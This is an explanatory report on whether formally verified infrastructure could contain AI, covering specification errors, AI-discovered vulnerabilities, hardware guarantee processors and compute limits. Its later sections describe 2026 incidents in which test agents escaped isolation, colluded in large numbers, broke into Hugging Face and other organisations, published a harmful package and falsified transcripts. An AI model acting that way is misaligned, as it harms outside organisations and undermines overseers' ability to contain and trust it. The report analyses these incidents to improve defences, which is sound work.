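For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four established unverified systems that do similar work. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems. But they warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems have more features and far more users. Most of the bugs in the unverified systems were in storage and management tools, which the verified prototypes largely lacked.

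Raw counts are no more useful for cryptography. Rogers says in *Using AISLE to Find Vulnerabilities in Amazon's Crypto Stack* that his company's AI found 12 vulnerabilities in the unverified library OpenSSL, almost the same number that Kobeissi reports for Cryspen. The libraries differ in size, age and how closely they have been examined, and both figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

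Verification has almost eliminated memory errors and mistakes in algorithms from the code it covers, and these are among the errors attackers most often exploit to take over a machine. The remaining failures occur mostly at the boundaries between verified and unverified code, between a program and its runtime, or between a standard and its formal specification. Defenders therefore have much less code to examine, but attackers also know to target those boundaries.

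Boundary failures can be as harmful as the errors that proofs prevent. One of Cryspen's libraries used a 32-bit message counter that could wrap round to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. The library would then reuse keystreams, with much the same result as the Wi-Fi flaw. A verified encryption algorithm inside the library would not have protected the messages.

### Specifications written by AI

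AI can make specification errors more dangerous when it writes both a program and its specification, because their errors are then no longer independent. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a verified component can violate a stated property only if the code is wrong and a matching error in the specification or tools hides the mistake. Suppose a programmer and a separate specification writer each misread 1 rule in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same rule in only 1 case in 10,000, and the error survives the proof only if they misread it in the same way. If one agent writes both from the same misreading, the rate of surviving errors stays close to 1 in 100.

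Philipp's agents also wrote many of the tests, so those tests could share the agents' mistakes. In one encryption method, an agent always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version. The proofs passed, and so did the official tests for that version. Official tests for the larger versions exposed the mistake. A standards project had written those tests, so the agent could not have influenced them.

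In long projects, an agent can also build on its own mistakes. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a researcher describes using an agent in 2025 to formalise a paper he had helped write. The agent occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and relied on those comments later. Lean raised no error, because the mistaken definitions were consistent. More than half of the Lean code was definitions, and a careful reviewer would have to read all of them.

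However, AI is also good at finding these errors. After the discovery of the SP1 jump bug, a researcher asked an agent to list every theorem with its assumptions and compare each one with the RISC-V description. The agent found the vacuous theorem and the wrong load sizes. Agents also helped find the flaws in Lean's runtime and its text function. Agents could also make Fonseca and colleagues' method of breaking programs more practical. The tool used in that work made random changes and needed more than 8,000 attempts, on average, to expose the gap in one IronFleet function, whereas an agent could choose changes that are likely to expose a gap.

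The best arrangement is therefore for one AI agent to write the program while people or an unrelated agent write the specification from the original standard, without seeing the code. Freer also recommends that someone other than the author read a formal statement before anyone starts to prove it. This separation works well for cryptography and instruction sets, which have detailed standards and public tests. It would be much less reliable for the access rules of an AI data centre, because no standard defines what each agent should be allowed to do.

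Translation tools need an independent check as well. Symbolic Software (2026) built Rust programs that passed ordinary tests but differed from the mathematical models that a tool called hax extracted from them. Each difference broke a security property, and hax gave no warning. To avoid relying on translation alone, AWS runs about 100 million tests each night comparing a 1,700-line Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules, with the production program.

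### Estimating the errors that remain

Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that the fair comparison is between verified software and software checked by other methods at the same cost. To test this directly, two teams could build the same gateway or isolation layer with equal budgets. One would verify it, and the other would spend the money on testing and AI audits. The same attackers would then examine both for a year and record where each flaw arose.

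Such a trial would not show how many specification errors nobody had found. Researchers could estimate that number by asking two groups to review the same specification separately. If one group finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$\dfrac{ab}{c}$.

For example, if the groups find 20 and 15 errors, with 12 in common, the estimated total is 25. Together they have found 23 different errors, so about two remain. This assumes that the groups search independently. If both tend to find the same easy errors, the estimate will be too low, so the groups should use different methods and different AI models.

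If repeated reviews of isolation policies and hardware models suggested that almost no errors remained, and attackers then found none, the critics' doubts about specifications would apply mainly to vague goals such as preventing harm. But if new reviewers kept finding serious errors in specifications that others had approved, cheaper proofs would do little to make the infrastructure safer.

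## The state of the infrastructure AI runs on

Most of the software that runs large AI models, tens of millions of lines, has no formal proof of any kind. In 2026, AI systems found flaws in widely used software much faster than people could fix them. Verified infrastructure can protect AI only if companies replace the unverified software with it, or install it underneath, before attackers have equally good tools for finding flaws.

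### What runs a large AI model

A question to a large AI model passes through many layers before an accelerator does any arithmetic. The cloud company's access rules determine whether it accepts the request, and an orchestration system has already assigned the model to particular machines. On each machine, a machine-learning framework turns the model into calls to a library of GPU programs, and a driver sends those programs to the accelerator. Linux runs underneath, often on a hypervisor. Firmware starts the machine, and separate management controllers can restart it.

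| Part | Common examples | Approximate size | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware and management controllers | Mostly manufacturers' own code | Rarely published | Amazon has proved some boot code free of memory errors |
| Hypervisor | KVM (part of Linux), AWS's Nitro | Rarely published | AWS's isolation engine on Graviton5 servers |
| Operating system | Linux | 40 million lines | None for the whole kernel |
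| Accelerator driver | Nvidia's driver | About a million lines for the open part | None published |
| Compute libraries | Nvidia's CUDA libraries | Mostly unpublished | Only simplified GPU programs |
| Machine-learning framework | PyTorch | More than a million lines | None for the framework |
| Orchestration | Kubernetes | More than a million lines | None for the whole system |
| Cloud console and access rules | Each cloud company's own | Unpublished | AWS's engine for access decisions, and checks on its customers' networks |

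An attacker can reach much less code than these sizes suggest, because most of Linux is drivers and a server uses only the few that match its hardware. But a single flaw in one of those drivers may be enough to take over the machine, because every driver inside the Linux kernel has full control of it.

The AI may also be the attacker. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on "self-attacks", in which an AI attacks the machines that host it, fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. An AI agent that runs its own programs is already inside the cluster, so it doesn't have to get past the outer defences.

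*Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), a joint report by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, DARPA and the Pentagon's research office, describes a similar problem in software generally. The agencies want people to be able to assess software under all conditions, which CISA later said include abnormal and hostile ones. When it announced the report, CISA (2025) blamed manufacturers for building software far beyond anyone's ability to understand. NASA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2026) applies the warning to the software on NASA's own missions. Only a proof could meet the agencies' standard, and it would do so only for the conditions included in its model.

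### Flaws that AI systems found in 2026

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in a later version of Firefox while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

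Anthropic initially kept Mythos Preview from the public because attackers could also use it to find software flaws. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software first. The partners include Nvidia, AWS and the Linux Foundation. By then, according to Anthropic (2026), the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic announced the addition of about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

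Some of the flaws were very old. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Miller, 2026) mentions a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Reviewers and automated tests had repeatedly missed both. Two examples are too few to show how old such flaws typically are.

Anthropic itself also scans open-source software and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces several of the figures for May, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

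| Open-source flaws of all severities | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by AI, including unreviewed findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws a week. At that patching rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no more reports arrived. The real backlog may be smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review and does not hear about every patch. However, Anthropic also had nearly 33,000 other findings that it had not yet reported.

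The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, write a report, design a patch and release it. A serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that own their code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software.

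Outsiders have questioned how serious the findings are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos and confirmed one vulnerability. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's ledger listed 202 fixed flaws while its dashboard showed 421. He works for a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check these comparisons. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details.

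These objections lower the count of serious flaws but do not change the overall conclusion. Outside reviewers confirmed 94% of the 6,376 findings they examined, although that figure includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or would not fix. Epoch AI, a research group, found a sharp increase in reported flaws using data that doesn't depend on Anthropic's totals. In June 2026, 21 major software organisations published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws as in any month before Mythos Preview's announcement. Part of the increase may reflect greater interest in looking for flaws.

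Anthropic's list of flaws found by its models includes 95 records from the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software flaws. Of these, 65 describe programs that read or write outside a buffer or use memory they have already released. Most of the others are logical errors, such as accepting a forged certificate or skipping a permission check. The list includes flaws in Linux, the encryption library OpenSSL, runc, which starts containers for systems like Kubernetes, and Firecracker, which runs virtual machines on AWS. Memory errors may be overrepresented because automatic tools can confirm them, whereas a person often has to judge whether a permission rule is wrong.

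### How well AI systems can attack

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures whether AI can carry out the rest. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also tested the model on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts.

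A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

AISI measures the trend by how long a human would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this task length doubled every 8 months, or almost tripled each year. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. AISI can't tell by how much, because Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt.

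The simulated networks had no human defenders, and the AI faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes later tests on real software, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This suggests strong conventional defences still help, though GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many challenges as its predecessor.

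Defenders also have to consider open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. AISI found that two recent such models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warns that this gap may not hold for the jump in ability made by Mythos Preview. If the gap does hold, defenders have about half a year after a leading model's release before almost anyone can search for the flaws that model can find.

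### Patching

Patching is the quickest remedy, but it removes only known flaws. After Mozilla fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many. A clean result from today's best model is therefore weak evidence of what the next one will find.

A published patch doesn't protect a machine until its operator installs it, and anyone can study the patch to learn what the flaw was. Large cloud companies can update their machines quickly, but many firmware updates require a restart, which is costly during a long training run.

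### Rewriting in a memory-safe language

A *memory-safe* language prevents whole classes of flaw. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects most code that could use memory after releasing it, and the running program checks each position in a buffer before writing there. If the faulty buffer program were rewritten in Rust, the sum of `off` and `len` could still wrap round in an ordinary release build and pass the first check. The program would then stop at the first attempt to write outside the buffer, so an attacker could crash it but not take it over.

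In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to port Bun, which he created, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript programs and is part of Claude Code. The agents ported 535,496 lines of its code in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. One copy wrote each change, and at least two others, which saw only the change and not the reasoning behind it, tried to show that it was wrong. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do the port.

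The new version fixed 128 bugs and ran 2–5% faster in his tests, but the port introduced 19 known faults, all since corrected. The agents copied one bug from the old code in which a list position was off by one. When the Rust program reached this error, it stopped instead of writing past the end of the list.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. Willison (2026) independently confirmed in July that Claude Code included the Rust version, which had not yet had a regular release.

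The agents could tell when they had finished because Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. The tests served much like the specification in a proof, so people didn't have to explain what each function should do. About 27,000 of the new version's 780,000 lines are in blocks marked *unsafe*, where the compiler relies on the programmer to avoid some memory errors. Bun also still contains large C and C++ libraries.

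At the same price per line, porting all 40 million lines of Linux would cost about $12 million, a small sum for a cloud company. But no test suite covers how Linux behaves with thousands of different devices, and a kernel needs more unsafe code because it controls hardware directly. The agents would also reproduce most of the logical errors in the existing code.

Companies can reduce memory errors without rewriting all their old code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in memory-safe languages. This approach relies partly on old code becoming safer as people find and fix its flaws. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD suggests that companies can't leave old code alone once attackers have strong AI.

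### Memory protection in hardware

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, builds similar protection into the processor with the hardware capabilities that CHERIoT-Ibex uses. A hidden tag stops programs from forging these capabilities. Existing C and C++ programs need to be recompiled, but usually with few changes. In 2021, Cambridge researchers adapted about six million lines of desktop software by changing roughly 1,600 of them (0.026%). They estimated that CHERI would have blocked nearly three quarters of the past vulnerabilities they examined.

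The main obstacle is that no mainstream server processor or AI accelerator supports CHERI. Arm built its Morello processor only as a research prototype. On 64-bit machines, CHERI doubles the size of each pointer, which uses more memory and can slow programs down. To stop programs from using released memory, the system must also find and cancel old pointers before it reuses the space. Only the manufacturer can recompile closed software to use the protection. Some Arm processors already offer a weaker method that labels memory with 4-bit tags. With random tags, a stray access has a 1 in 16 chance of going undetected, and an attacker who can restart the program can try again.

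### Replacing software with verified versions

Verification can remove both memory errors and logical errors, as long as the specification rules them out. It can also work in a heavily used system. Amazon's engineers spent four years building a verified replacement for the AWS engine that decides access requests, about a billion of them a second. The replacement had to give the same answers as the old engine because customers relied on those answers. It went into service in 2024 and was three times as fast as the old engine.

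AI has since made proofs easier to produce, and companies now hope to sell verification more widely. Metz reported in the *New York Times* that start-ups including &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence are building AI that verifies software in Lean. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, expects the methods that recently produced mathematical proofs to work for software too. But Metz notes that someone must first specify how each application should behave.

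| Approach | Flaws it prevents | Main cost | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Those that somebody has found | Staff time | Too few maintainers; slow installation |
| Memory-safe rewriting | Most memory errors | About 31 cents a line for Bun | Poor test suites; code that controls hardware |
| CHERI | Most memory errors, including those in old C and C++ code | New processors and larger pointers | No mainstream server chips; recompilation |
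| Verified replacement | Violations of the specification | Experts' time to write and review specifications | Incomplete specifications; constant changes to software |

Closed source limits every approach. Outsiders can sometimes prove things about a closed program by analysing its machine code, as the Signal project did for an open program, but normally only the owner can change a GPU driver or sign new firmware. Compatibility is the other common difficulty. Customers' programs may depend on a component's undocumented behaviour or even its bugs, so anyone who replaces the component must either reproduce that behaviour or persuade customers to change their programs.

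### An order for replacement

Small parts that are exposed to attackers should be replaced first, along with parts that many others depend on. Parts that need new chips or a manufacturer's cooperation will take longer to replace.

1. **Access rules and network settings.** Tools such as Tiros can already check these, and operators can correct a mistake without replacing any software. AISI has used leading AI models to look for similar mistakes in its own research platform.
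2. **Cryptographic libraries and network gateways.** Attackers can send data to them directly, and published standards provide much of the specification. Engineers can verify the cryptography and rewrite the code that reads incoming messages in Rust.
3. **The isolation layer beneath virtual machines.** Other cloud companies could follow AWS in putting a small verified component under their existing hypervisors.
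4. **Boot firmware and management controllers.** These can take over a whole machine but are much smaller than Linux. Large customers could demand source code and proofs when they order new servers.
5. **Accelerator drivers and firmware.** Manufacturers could begin with the smaller proof about memory access suggested earlier.
6. **Linux, orchestration and machine-learning frameworks.** Operators can confine these first and rewrite the most exposed parts gradually.

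Confinement only partly protects a model's weights. The framework usually keeps them in the same virtual machine as the code that handles customers' requests, so a flaw in the framework could expose them even if the hypervisor were perfect. To guard against this, operators would have to move the weights into a separate component that accepts only a few kinds of request.

Existing hardware is less of an obstacle for AI than for most industries, because AI companies are buying new machines quickly, while a power station or hospital might keep its old equipment for decades. If an AI company doubled its fleet every year, the machines it bought in the last two years would make up three quarters of the total. Most of that company's computing could therefore run on a suitable secure chip within two years of the chip going on sale.

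### Signs that replacement is keeping pace

The number of published flaws is a poor measure of progress, because it rises when people search harder and falls when they lose interest. A better test would be to have the newest AI model search the old and new versions of a component, with the same budget for each. If the model found 50 serious flaws in the old version and two in the new one, the replacement would clearly have helped. Testers should repeat the comparison with each new, stronger model to see whether the advantage lasts.

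From May to November 2026, maintainers patched only about 15 flaws for every 100 new reports from Anthropic. To keep pace, a company would have to fix serious flaws at least as fast as it learned of them and install the fixes on all its machines within about four months, the low end of AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The most direct measure is the amount of unverified code that, if compromised, would let an attacker read the model's weights or another customer's data. It can grow even while engineers verify old components, because AI agents now write new code so quickly. If an AI company cut it from millions of lines to under 100,000 within two years, and independent experts confirmed the count, that would be strong evidence that verified systems could arrive in time to be useful. If it kept rising, the company would still depend mainly on finding and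 patching flaws before attackers could use them.

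## What verified infrastructure would and would not prevent

If verified systems arrived in time, how much they improved safety would depend on how people used them. The main proposed uses are to keep an AI on its permitted machines, protect model weights from theft, limit computing, and check compliance with agreements between states. Each use needs its own theorem, which would leave some harms uncovered.

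### Keeping an AI on its permitted machines

Engineers would need to prove that, whatever programs the AI runs, every message leaving its cluster passes through a gateway that forwards only messages satisfying a stated rule. They would have to combine three of the proofs described earlier, which cover the isolation on each machine, the network between the machines, and the gateway's code.

The AI could still misuse the messages the rule permits. It could also do damage inside the cluster, for example by deleting data or sabotaging the research it is meant to help with.

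### Protecting model weights

For model weights, the theorem is that unencrypted copies exist only inside approved devices, and that these devices release only answers and encrypted copies that other approved devices can read. The specification must also limit how much data can leave the devices.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If the gateway provably releases at most 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who controls everything behind it needs at least 100 days to get the whole model out, unless the weights can be compressed. But a popular service might send a billion two-kilobyte answers a day, which is two terabytes. A limit on total output high enough to allow that would give almost no protection, so the operator would need separate limits for each customer.

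Weight theft is also harder to prevent than many other violations because the thief has to succeed only once. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that breaking into a single device might be enough to steal data, while evading a licence rule might require changes to thousands or millions of chips. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth in importance, one place above formal verification. A company needs both, since a proof about the module's software is of little use if a thief can open the module and read its memory.

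Even if nobody stole the weights, a competitor could train an imitation on the model's answers, and a customer could misuse the model through its normal interface.

### A guarantee processor beside each AI chip

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more detailed version of provably compliant hardware. ARIA commissioned the work, and Ammann and Dalrymple are co-authors. Their design, called a flexHEG, has two main parts:

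- The *guarantee processor* is a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the instructions and data that pass in either direction.
- The *secure enclosure* surrounds both processors and their memory. If someone tampers with it, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also destroy the AI chip.

The guarantee processor records what the chip does, checks the record against a rule and signs a certificate of the result. A developer could use the certificate to show that training a model took less than a stated amount of computing, without revealing the model or the exact amount. The processor could also enforce the rule by blocking the chip. To keep the rules current, it could stop the chip unless the owner installed an update about every three months. It would accept an update only if enough members of a named group had signed it.

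Petrie and Aarne think the best place for a guarantee processor is the network card that joins AI chips to the rest of the data centre, because another company can replace it without redesigning the chip. They estimate that encrypting all traffic on the faster links between Nvidia's H100 chips would take computing power equal to about 3% of each chip's.

The design relies mainly on open-source plans, outside audits and inspections of randomly chosen devices, and makes only minor use of formal verification. Proofs could strengthen it considerably. Engineers could try to prove that no data bypasses the guarantee processor, that its keys never leave it, that it never installs an update with too few signatures, and that its record never understates the work done. The enclosure would still need physical tests. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, though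 they can't say what this would cost per device.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that an outside project would cost between $10 million and $100 million. Their figures for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. If the devices fit easily into existing machines, deployment could take two to four years. If manufacturers have to build them into new chips, it would take an estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years, made up of one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which would be only just possible even on their faster estimate.

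One reported prototype measures a chip's power use. Such measurements are hard to fake without physical access, but they reveal much less than a processor that reads the data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual" and recommends developing two simpler mechanisms in parallel, offline licensing and fixed sets. Offline licensing works much like the token scheme described earlier, while a fixed set limits which other chips a chip can work closely with. This advice fits the evidence on how much work proofs take, because a licence check is far smaller than software that has to analyse a whole training run.

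### Limiting computing

To enforce a limit on training, the devices must never record less computing than a model used. A single running total does not work when many chips share the job, because it can count the same operations twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000, B sends its result back with a total of 3,000. Adding that total to A's own 2,000 gives 5,000, although the chips performed only 3,000.

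Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each device keep a separate count for every chip. Let $C_i(j)$ be device *i*'s count of the operations performed by chip *j*. The count goes along with any data that device *i* sends. A device that receives data compares the two counts for each chip and keeps the larger one:

$C_i(j) \leftarrow \max(C_i(j),\ C_k(j))$,

where *k* is the sender. In the example, A ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total.

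The invariant is that $C_i(j)$ is at least the number of chip *j*'s operations that could have influenced the data now on chip *i*. Computing raises the chip's own count, and receiving data never lowers any count, so the invariant holds after every step. A proof assistant could easily check this argument, but showing that a device counts its own chip's operations correctly is harder.

A developer could also split one large run into several smaller ones by saving a partly trained model and bringing it back as "outside data". Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors approve such data or that the devices delay it. With a limit of $10^{26}$ operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer who wanted $10^{27}$ operations would need ten runs in a row and spend more than two years waiting.

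The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. As training methods improve, developers can make equally capable models with fewer operations, so a limit that the devices enforce perfectly could still become too high.

### Checking agreements between states

Rival states could use the same devices to check an agreement without revealing their research to each other. They would need a proof that a device signs a claim only if the claim is true of the work it recorded. Signed claims from every registered chip could then show that no registered cluster had exceeded an agreed limit.

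Such certificates cover only registered chips, so states would also have to monitor chip factories and search for secret data centres. A state that can make its own chips could leave the agreement by making them without the devices. Petrie and Aarne add that a state involved in designing the enclosure might deliberately include a weakness. Some claims are also hard to make meaningful. For example, a device can certify that a model failed a test of dangerous abilities, but the developer might have trained the model to fail. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

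Perfect checks may not be necessary. Petrie and colleagues describe a simple model in which an agreement is stable if a state that cheats has at most a 75% chance of winning the race, uncontrolled development has at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and states value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the agreement. The figures are easy to check roughly. If the agreement is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, a cheating state can expect

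$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01$,

so it gains almost nothing by cheating. If faster detection cut its chance of winning to 50%, it could expect only about 0.68. By this reckoning, certificates that merely make cheating quicker to detect would be valuable. But governments may disagree with these numbers, especially the chance of catastrophe.

### What the incidents of 2026 depended on

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. The disclosures are detailed enough to consider which steps formal verification could have prevented.

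OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents left an isolated test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their answers.

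The other disclosure was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations.

| Step | Main cause | What a proof could have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service that supplied software packages | Access that OpenAI had given them | Nothing, unless the specification also required the service to keep agents apart |
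| They reached the internet through that service | Unknown software flaws | Ruled out the flaws |
| They used Hugging Face customers' credentials | Valid credentials that people had left in public | Nothing |
| They took over some of Hugging Face's servers | Unknown software flaws, with the credentials | Ruled out the flaws, if Hugging Face had verified its own software |
| One agent took over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | The application required no login | Ruled it out, if the customer's settings were in scope |
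| They took over a research cluster at OpenAI | Software flaws, including a published one in Linux, and keys obtained earlier | Ruled out the flaws or confined the agents |
| Claude reached the internet | Wrong configuration | Exposed the open path before the test |
| Claude entered other organisations' systems | Mostly weak passwords, missing logins and basic flaws | Ruled out the flaws, and the settings if in scope |
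| Claude published a harmful package that 15 systems ran | A public registry that accepts packages from anyone | Nothing about publication, though isolation could have limited the damage |

Formally verifying the cluster's routes to the internet would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, though not every step of it. According to OpenAI's technical report, network controls blocked the agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through the package service, which had its own internet connection for downloading software. An engineer trying to prove that the cluster had no route to the internet would have found this connection immediately and had to verify the service or disconnect it. After the attack, OpenAI removed the service from that environment.

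The incident also shows why patching may be too slow. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI blocked the known flaws in the service. It resumed the tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet through a different flaw. A proof that covered the whole service would have ruled out the known flaws and the new one.

Modal's experience is more encouraging. The agent controlled the customer's application, but Modal reported that it did not breach the platform or the isolation between customers. One case is weak evidence of how strong that isolation was, though.

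Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, the machines had internet access that neither company knew about. Anthropic's models therefore didn't have to defeat any isolation to get online. Network verification could have found the open path if its model of the network had included Irregular's machines. Looking for bad behaviour was much less efficient. Only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in, so a reviewer who read 100 runs at random would have had less than a 0.5% chance of seeing one.

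People's decisions also mattered, and proofs about the machines would not have changed them. An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' messages and forbidden internet use in late May. On June 27, staff traced an alert to the tests but saw no need to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

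Simpler measures might also have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. That is a large improvement, but the result only shows how often these models misbehaved, and determined agents or a different model might behave worse. A proof about the route out of the test environment would hold regardless of which model was running or how it behaved.

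Proofs could also help with monitoring. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Engineers could put the log in a separate component and prove that it accurately records every command that runs and that no agent can change the entries. People would still have to interpret the record, but they could trust that it was complete.

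### Harm that the proofs would not cover

Persuasion is the clearest example of harm through a permitted channel. An AI that may send text to people can try to deceive them, and no proof about the processor or network can show whether the text is helpful or manipulative. Petrie and colleagues describe the same difficulty with software flaws, where a device can detect that an AI is looking for them but not whether its user wants to repair or exploit them. Verified infrastructure can still control who receives the text, how much they receive, and whether anyone reviews it first. Those limits are most useful for an AI with a narrow job, and would leave most of the persuasion risk in place for a general assistant with millions of users.

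Proofs also don't prevent misuse by people with legitimate access. An employee who can approve new software can approve a harmful version, and the machine will correctly run it. Petrie and Aarne's rule that several parties must sign each update makes this harder. If each of five key holders has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 0.12%. A proof can guarantee that the machine counts the signatures correctly, but not that the signers are independent. If one manager can put pressure on all five, the 0.12% figure no longer applies, so the key holders should work for different organisations.

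Proofs about one company's machines also don't constrain an AI that runs elsewhere. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its agents' abilities soon. Petrie and colleagues accept that flexHEGs could govern only the AI that needs the most computing, because some people will always have other chips. But they argue that a model trained on these devices could be kept on them, so the most capable models need not spread. This works only where developers agree to it or governments require it. Protection from other models would depend on Omohundro's other aim, securing the machines they might attack. Hugging Face, for example, could have protected itself by verifying its own software, whatever OpenAI did.

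Critics also worry that a proof would make people careless, but the July disclosures show that people can be overconfident without one. In its instructions, Anthropic wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access, which led the models to treat real companies as part of the exercise. A formal model at least puts such assumptions in writing, but they can go out of date. OpenAI concludes from the attack that establishing security guarantees once is not enough, because a series of unrelated changes can open a gap. It recommends that companies continually use their own AI agents to try to break the guarantees, which is good advice for verified systems too.

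### How much partial verification would help

Incomplete proofs help more against attacks that need several gaps, but an AI needs only one to escape or steal weights. If a cluster has 20 ways out and engineers verify 18, agents as persistent as OpenAI's will probably find the other two. Proofs about a large share of the software may therefore add little unless they cover every exit, and proofs about the exits alone could provide most of the benefit. A company can reduce the work by removing the exits it doesn't need, as OpenAI did, and verifying the rest.

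Partial coverage would still help limit computing, because a developer needs many chips to train a leading model. If the devices covered 90% of the world's AI chips, a developer who avoided them could use at most the remaining 10%. A training run that would take a month on all the chips would then take at least ten months, giving others more time to notice. Petrie and colleagues also point out that two states could test a model together using a few trustworthy machines, long before either had replaced its data centres.

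An AI company can complete a boundary around its own cluster without waiting for competitors or governments. The boundary would protect strongly against an AI that tries to leave through the network, less against thieves with physical access to the hardware, and very little against an AI that does harm through the work people have asked it to do.
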